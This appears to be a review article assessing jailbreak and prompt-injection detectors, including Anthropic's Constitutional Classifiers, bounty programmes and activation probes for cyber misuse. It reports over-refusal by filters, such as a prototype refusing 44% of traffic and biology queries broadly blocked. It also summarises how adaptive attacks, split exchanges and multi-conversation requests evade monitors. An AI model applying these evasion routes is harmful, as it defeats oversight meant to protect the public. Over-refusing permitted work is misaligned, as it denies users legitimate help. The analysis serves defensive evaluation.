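Developers usually train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin shows how much this inflates the result, using his own activation probe, a detector that reads the numbers inside Llama-3.1-8B. Tested in the usual way, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. When he instead tested it on each dataset after training it only on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means that a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%.

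Accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Probes on three other models showed similar or larger losses in AUC.

Part of the explanation may be that many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. One of the harmless sets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. A detector can learn that anything resembling an Enron email is safe, and may then miss an instruction hidden in an email. Fomin trained a classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, so the prompts do contain clues to their source. He tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

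Other tests show the same weakness. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), Deepset's detector caught 98.3% of the injections in a public dataset that Deepset had trained it on, while ProtectAI's detector and the paper's own each caught fewer than half. On Fomin's wider collection, Deepset's detector still caught 99.8% of attacks, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, so a high recall may mean only that a detector flags nearly everything.

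The DeBERTa-v3 researchers also tried to fix a gap with more training examples. Their detector caught only 23.3% of attacks with disguised wording. After they added 24 disguised or split-up attacks to the training data, it caught 96.0%. However, the share of harmless prompts in the same disguise that it handled correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data contained no harmless prompts of this kind, so the detector learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of an attack.

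*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) is an independent developer's report on his own tool. One of the tool's detectors looks for sudden changes in writing style within a document. It made no mistakes on a test set the developer generated, but caught none of the 30 hidden instructions in a new set of 50 business documents. Combined with two other techniques, it caught 22 of the 30.

Hidden instructions are harder to detect than jailbreaks because they can look like any other sentence in an email. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's detector and both versions of Prompt Guard 2, setting each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on one public dataset and keeping it for all the other tests. The detectors missed 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, but 22% to 90% of hidden instructions to insert scams or misinformation into an answer. They missed 69% to 97% of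 those that only changed the answer's form, for instance by making the model reply in another language.

An operator may not mind if a detector misses an instruction to translate text, because an unwanted translation does little damage. Still, the pattern suggests that the detectors respond more to harmful or suspicious wording than to an instruction appearing where none belongs. ProtectAI's detector gave one group of harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 within an ordinary document.

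Biswas also reports that the detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. This is not very surprising, because his thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, so every missed attack had to score below 0.028. But it does mean that a service that sends only borderline cases to a second check would never recheck these attacks.

Some of the misses came from the choice of threshold rather than from poor ranking of prompts. Biswas prompted a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as a fourth detector, and it missed 80.5% of the instructions that changed the form of an answer. Yet its AUC on them was 0.909, and it flagged just 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught many more attacks with a modest rise in false alarms. Operators therefore need to set thresholds using samples of their own traffic, which is easier for a provider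 that builds classifiers for its own service than for someone who downloads a ready-made one.

### Harmless lookalikes and adaptive attackers

Trained detectors also raise false alarms over particular words. In Biswas's tests, the three detectors flagged 13% to 46% of a collection of harmless prompts containing phrases typical of injections. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) reported a similar problem with jailbreak detectors. Seven detectors flagged 3% to 55% of a public collection of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, like a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had set most of these detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts.

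The detector with the 55% rate was also the best at catching jailbreaks, with a recall of 99%. When the researchers added harmless lookalikes to its training data, its false-positive rate on them fell to 26% and its recall stayed the same. Most of the other detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, and the recall of one fell from 73% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues then designed jailbreaks to evade each of four detectors that rely on a model's internal signals. They tested the detectors on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. Recall ranged from 38% to 83% against jailbreaks not designed to evade the detectors. Against those that were, it fell to between 0% and 28% on Llama-2-7B and to zero for all four detectors on Vicuna-7B. On average, 60% of these attacks on Llama-2-7B and 88% of those on Vicuna-7B both got a harmful answer and escaped detection.

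The attacker in these tests had complete access to the model and the detector, which a customer of a commercial service doesn't have. Both models are also small and date from 2023. The results are most relevant to operators who combine a public model with a public detector, since an attacker can download both and practise in private. Zhang and colleagues also propose a detector that tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer. Its recall was 76% to 85% against the strongest attack they devised for it, but the tests included no attacks on it by other researchers.

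The best adaptive injection succeeded on just 3% of test prompts against one detector in the Gemini report, probably because that detector never sees the attacker's text. It receives only the user's request and the model's proposed action, and judges whether the action fits the request. For example, sending an email doesn't fit a request for a summary. However, all of the adaptive injections tried to steal a passport number, which is an easy mismatch to spot. If a user asks the assistant to forward some emails and an injection changes only the recipient, the action may still look plausible. The researchers did not measure how often this detector blocks legitimate actions.

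Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* did far worse, with adaptive attacks succeeding against them more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider detectors "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Biswas's jailbreak results support this. The three detectors caught 86% to 99% of the jailbreaks in a public collection, which is where an attacker with little skill or patience would look for one. But both versions of Prompt Guard 2 also flagged 17% to 20% of the harmless prompts in that collection, so an operator who wanted this protection with fewer wrongful refusals would have to raise the threshold and accept more missed jailbreaks.

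## Constitutional Classifiers: Anthropic's filters on prompts and outputs

A provider that builds its own detector, instead of downloading one, can train it on attacks against its own model and keep it private. Since January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described several versions of such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers. The system first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Anthropic extended it to hacking in 2026.

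The filters stopped most jailbreaks in published tests, and the 2026 design increases computation by only about 1%. But expert testers at least partly broke two versions that had performed well in bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for successful attacks.

### From a written list to training data

The constitution is a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for chemical weapons. The constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbids acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

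A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, then answers them. A second model removes any refusals. Software then produces more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A third model generates new attacks from descriptions of known attack techniques. Finally, the researchers add harmless prompts collected by contractors.

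The permitted categories are essential for limiting wrongful refusals. Sharma and colleagues applied the variations to harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so that the classifiers would not treat disguise itself as a sign of attack, as the DeBERTa-v3 detector did. Anthropic can block something new, or stop blocking something, by editing the list, generating new data and retraining.

### Scoring an answer as it streams

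The first version used two classifiers, both language models with additional training. The input classifier judged the whole prompt. Because chatbots display their answers as they generate them, the output classifier estimated after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the service cut the answer off.

The training data has only one label per answer, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training minimises this loss:

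loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate after token t. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The next-token loss maintains the model's general ability to predict text, and λ sets the weight of that loss.

A service can't take back a decision to stop. If the raw scores for four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the user never sees the fourth token, so its low score is irrelevant. The running maximum, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, describes the situation better. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, though, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the adjustment. Sharma and colleagues moved gradually from one to the other:

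pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

In this formula, s is the raw score, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### The tests of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty programme on an early prototype. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about CBRN weapons. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they usually report the total as "over 3,000".

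A model graded each answer against a checklist of details that appeared in answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the average score of that model's answers. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on definitions. Nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. At the stricter standard of matching the unguarded model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues think many of the successful answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because long answers could score points without giving practical help.

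Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions in a row. In a simplified version of their calculation, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each step and can't use a partial one, so a ten-step process succeeds 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from other sources. They describe their model as illustrative.

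The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. No provider could sell a service that refused so many requests, so the bounty shows that strict filters can resist attack but doesn't establish whether filters lenient enough for commercial use can too.

To make a usable version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They tested it with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports that 86% of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts the company generated succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

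The refusal rate on ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions. A similar system that covered all CBRN weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the increase here was small partly because the classifiers covered a narrower subject.

The drop from 86% to 4.4% was measured in a static test. Some attacks were of types not in the training data, and some were designed against classifier-guarded systems, but nobody adjusted them to get past these particular classifiers.

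### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers against adaptive attackers by letting anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

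The demonstration was easier for attackers in some ways than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. But the demonstration may have been a mild test in other ways, because the prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 were modest and Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

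The prototype had withstood a similar amount of effort, but the two programmes differed in their questions, participants and feedback. The difference in results is consistent with the prototype being secure partly because of its 44% refusal rate, but does not prove it.

### The redesign of January 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system because further testing had exposed a weakness. The first version's two classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, so attackers could arrange an exchange in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own, although the two together clearly were.

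Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive wrong answers. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could do even less damage.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt, then checks it together with the answer as the model writes. A classifier can recognise an answer in coded language more easily when it has also read the instructions for the code. This change made the filter use 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the output.

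**A cheap first stage.** To cut this cost, the researchers used a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 forerunner of the redesign, give the cost as:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

In the 2026 paper's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, about 77% of it from the first stage. Together with newer models and better software, the cascade reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. The updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three.

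A cascade also creates a new weak point, according to the earlier 2025 work. If an attacker gets the weak first stage to classify a harmful prompt as harmless, the strong stage never checks it.

**A linear probe.** Since the first stage accounted for most of the remaining cost, the researchers replaced it with an activation probe. The probe multiplies each of the numbers that Claude computes internally for a token, called activations, by a learned weight and adds up the results:

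zₜ = v · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations from all layers at token t, and v and b are the probe's learned settings. A positive score z means harm is more likely than not. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-weight version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-weight version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

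A single odd token can produce a high score, so in training the researchers averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, and the probe raises no alarm. On the live service, they use a running average that weights recent tokens more heavily and requires storing only one number.

The loss function solves another problem. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for that paragraph, because half of the examples that start with it carry the label "harmful". The researchers instead weighted each position by its smoothed score z̄ₜ:

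loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The function σ turns a score into a probability, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

A harmful conversation might have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions, which give weights of about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. The loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 under equal weights, so training barely penalises the probe for treating the harmless beginning as harmless. If the whole conversation is harmless, the same scores give a loss of 2.10, compared with 0.74 under equal weights. The method therefore penalises a confident false alarm heavily, which makes sense because one such alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

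On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe that used every layer of the model missed 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

**A combined score.** The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so using both works better than using either alone. The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges it calculates:

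final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the conversation would continue, even though the probe's score alone is above the threshold.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The paper's 2025 predecessor, however, noted that probes, which read these activations, might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on such detectors show that this can happen, at least when the attacker has full access to the model.

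### Results for the four systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested each stage of the redesign with bounty programmes. They counted high-risk finds, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight CBRN questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. The number of queries varied between rounds, so their main measure was high-risk finds per thousand queries.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk finds | Finds per thousand queries | Refusals on live traffic |
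|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs. This saving is easy to believe because it follows from how the system works. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

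The evidence for better security is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. At the first generation's rate, that many queries would have produced between three and four. If the two systems were equally secure, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which is higher than the rate measured for the first generation.

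The rounds also differed in ways that affect the count. The first-generation filter guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Opus 4 and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. For the two later systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists. These changes probably helped attackers. But Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them, and stopped charging queries against a participant's credit. People with free queries may use more for each discovery, which lowers the discovery rate even if the defence hasn't improved.

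Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak again depends on the definition. No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. One attack got answers to at least six, however, and the paper itself defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions.

The bounty on the two-stage cascade produced no jailbreak that answered every question in detail, but a footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system. They needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty therefore measures what its participants can do with the access and incentives they have, and a well-equipped group may do better. The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the final system.

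Anthropic designed the filters, ran the tests, chose the questions and set the grading rules. It also published the unfavourable footnote, and it had good reason to want attackers to find flaws before release. Still, all eight questions concern weapons, so the results provide little evidence about fraud, harassment or other misuse.

### Why the first generation has two refusal rates

Anthropic's publications give two refusal figures for the first generation, 0.38% and 0.073%. Sharma and colleagues found a 0.38% increase in refusals in their sample of 5,000 conversations, using the chemical-weapons classifiers of early 2025. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design to cover all CBRN weapons and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In its first week on live traffic, this system refused 0.073%.

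Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct against a baseline of 0.38%. Against the rebuilt version's 0.073%, the drop is only 32%. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused fewer requests than the final system.

The refusal rate is low by any of these measures. At 0.05%, the filter stops 500 requests in a million. Real weapons requests are rare, so most of those 500 could still be harmless, and the paper doesn't report precision on live traffic.

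### Fable 5 and the extension to hacking

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building competing models. When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. When one fires in software that developers have connected to Fable 5, they get a refusal by default.

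Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a hacking filter with the same basic design as the 2026 weapons filter. A probe checks all traffic, and a separate classifier examines whatever the probe flags. Training put extra weight on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

Long tasks are harder to judge than single questions. In a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. The number of flagged runs doesn't show how much useful work the model had done before then.

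A public bounty competition on Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable's, drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak, but two narrower jailbreaks each worked on one of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic lists several reasons to be cautious about these results. Participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and the entry requirements and short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable.

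The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against using the time taken as a measure of relative robustness, because the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

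Other outside tests had mixed results:

| Tester | System | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one attack | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Not given | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
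| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

The unnamed partner ran a static test. AISI's testers developed new attacks and had their first success, a partial one, within hours, although it did not give them reliable control of long tasks. Anthropic had written that it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

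Anthropic also built an automated attacker that can undo a blocked step and try again, for up to 400 turns. It completed 73% of its hacking tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. This attacker adapts, but it is only one attacker, and Anthropic also used automated attacks to improve the classifiers.

### Fable 5.1 and harm spread over several conversations

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported no sign of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Anthropic rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. An attack that works on one task and takes an expert a week would not be critical, so the finding does not rule out attacks of that kind.

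Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. The firm found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted security work and that the other ten consisted of individually permitted requests that never revealed the overall goal. Four of those ten led to a working attack, with a less capable model supplying the decisive parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results without Fable's help.

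Scoring the whole exchange was meant to catch harm that can't be seen in the prompt or the answer alone. It can't catch requests that are dangerous only when someone combines them elsewhere. Detecting those requires comparing conversations, as OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to do.

Gray Swan, another testing company, ran an automated attacker with 100 harmful and 100 borderline questions. The attacker obtained useful information on two questions, both borderline. Gray Swan also ran 24 scenarios with known software flaws and got no working attacks.

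### Filters that did not run

Flaws in the software around a classifier can matter as much as flaws in the classifier. The 128 extra tokens in the first bounty are a small example. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that the classifiers had been off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

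This doesn't affect the measured success rates, which describe the filters when they are running. But it means those rates don't measure the security of everything Anthropic operates. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson from their own tests and recommended checking the system from end to end.

### Wrongly refused requests in 2026

The first prototype's problem returned in a milder form with Fable 5. At its launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* gives the company's estimate that they fire in less than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with the January system's 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover more subjects. Even so, regular users would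 notice a filter that fires in one session out of 20 or 30.

The filters affected biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It believed the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon, and building a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users whose queries were blocked usually got an answer from a less capable model, which was less disruptive than an outright refusal.

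The August 2026 update shows the practical advantage of a written constitution. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Users could ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Anthropic still considered the model unsuitable for professional biology research.

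Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and borderline research requests, but it published no recall figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy and how much from leniency.

The hacking filter changed in a similar way. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, which helps people repair their own software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more common among attackers. In Anthropic's tests, the filter blocked far less defensive programming than Fable 5's had at launch, though still more than that of Opus 5, a less capable model with looser safeguards. Anthropic kept this wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

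## Activation probes for cyber misuse: Gemini and Beam

Anthropic's first published probes were designed to detect questions about weapons. Hacking is harder to detect because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out, the AI capabilities that help defenders find and repair flaws can also help criminals exploit them.

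Google DeepMind and Reflection AI also published detailed tests of probes for this task in 2026, DeepMind for its Gemini models and Reflection for Beam, a model with public weights. Both teams' probes need very little compute and catch most known attacks, but neither team has shown that its probe withstands attackers who adapt to it.

### Why hacking is hard to classify

Many professionals scan networks and write code that exploits software flaws, whereas few people have a good reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent. Reflection's researchers treat patch development as always harmless and credential theft as always harmful. Tasks in between, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), are harmful only if the purpose is malicious, which a detector has to infer from context. Hacking also resembles ordinary programming, so a detector that is slightly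 too sensitive will interrupt many legitimate users.

The sessions are also long. Half of Reflection's test sessions exceed 19,000 tokens, and the longest has 221,000. One session can contain a harmful request, a refusal and much harmless work.

### Why probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, using only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

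That probe averages the scores of all tokens, so ordinary text can hide an attack, as it does when a filter computes perplexity over a whole prompt. For example, if a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 with 100 other tokens but −0.999 with 900,000, which is below an alarm threshold of 0.

An attention probe uses a weighted average, so that suspicious tokens count for more:

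score = Σⱼ wⱼ × vⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

Here vⱼ is a token's score and aⱼ measures its relevance. If aⱼ is higher by 6 for the harmful tokens, each counts about 403 times as much as an ordinary one. The short prompt then scores 4.99, but the long one still scores −0.74, because its 900,000 ordinary tokens together outweigh the harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues' first fix, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. Extra text can no longer dilute an attack's score, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Their second fix takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

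The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that resembles MultiMax.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Best ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
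| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The new designs achieve similar results after training on short prompts alone. However, AlphaEvolve's search used errors on long prompts to choose which designs to keep.

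The table is less informative about linear probes in general. Kramár and colleagues suspect that their linear probes performed worse because they had tuned the training settings for larger probes. They also tested only probes that read a single layer of the model, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer.

### Reworded attacks and a second check by Gemini

The researchers chose the ten-token design for further work. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, but 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns. When another language model reworded the harmful requests, the probe missed 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the reworded requests, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%.

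The reworded set was only partly adaptive. The attacking model got one attempt per request and no feedback, although the researchers had used AlphaEvolve to improve its instructions. In earlier trials they gave it feedback over ten rounds, which worked no better than repeating the first round ten times. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A LessWrong post, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, credits probes with "production-ready jailbreak robustness", which overstates the robustness of the Gemini probes.

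The researchers combined each detector's error rates into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The chosen probe's weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The results table lists a close variant at 2.50%, also worse than Flash and Pro, although the paper's text says this variant outperformed all the language models. The probe's main advantage is therefore its cost, which is less than one ten-thousandth of a language model's.

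Like Anthropic, Google combines the two in a cascade. Very low or very high probe scores settle a request, and only the requests in between go to Flash. Kramár and colleagues give the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and put the cost at roughly one-fiftieth of using Flash for every request. All of these figures imply that the cascade costs less than a tenth as much as Flash alone. It also made fewer errors than either detector alone, but the margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving.

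The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The published tests cover only users' input, so they don't show whether a probe can detect when an agent starts to do something harmful.

### Iris Cyber Probe

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which scores every token that Beam reads or writes. Beam has 501 billion weights, and the probe has about 350,000.

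For each token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one of Beam's layers and condenses them to 64. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers and calculates a harm score from it. A probe with such a memory is called recurrent. The update rule for each number in the memory is:

new value = (1 − g) × old value + g × candidate

The probe calculates the candidate and g, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the old value is 0.9 and the candidate is 0.1, then g = 0.05 gives a new value of 0.86 and g = 0.9 gives 0.18. The probe can therefore retain a sign of malicious intent through thousands of routine tokens, whereas a running average loses it at a fixed rate. The memory never grows, so scoring a token takes the same amount of computation at the end of a long session as at the beginning.

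The training data also differ from Google's. Alfano and colleagues used 52,387 sessions from deployed systems, outside suppliers and their own automated attacker. A language model divided each session into parts, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and a language model judge labelled each part harmful or harmless. This produced just over a million labelled parts. Training emphasises the highest-scoring tokens in each part, a method adapted from Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe.

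Labelling each part of a session separately lets the probe learn that a refusal is harmless even when it follows a harmful request. The researchers tested how much this matters by training otherwise identical probes on part labels and on one label per session. They measured the AUC at false-positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On requests, probes trained on part labels scored 0.900 and those trained on session labels scored 0.641. Session labels were slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

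### How the results change with the test

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three general language models that read the text, including Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Each language model got the same written policy and scored the conversation one part at a time, with the earlier parts as context. The researchers set every detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

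| Test | Measure | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | Harmful parts flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Agent sessions | Harmless parts flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Agent sessions | Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Agent sessions | Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | Harmless sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Single requests | Harmful requests flagged | 78.7% | 75.5% |
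| Single requests | Harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

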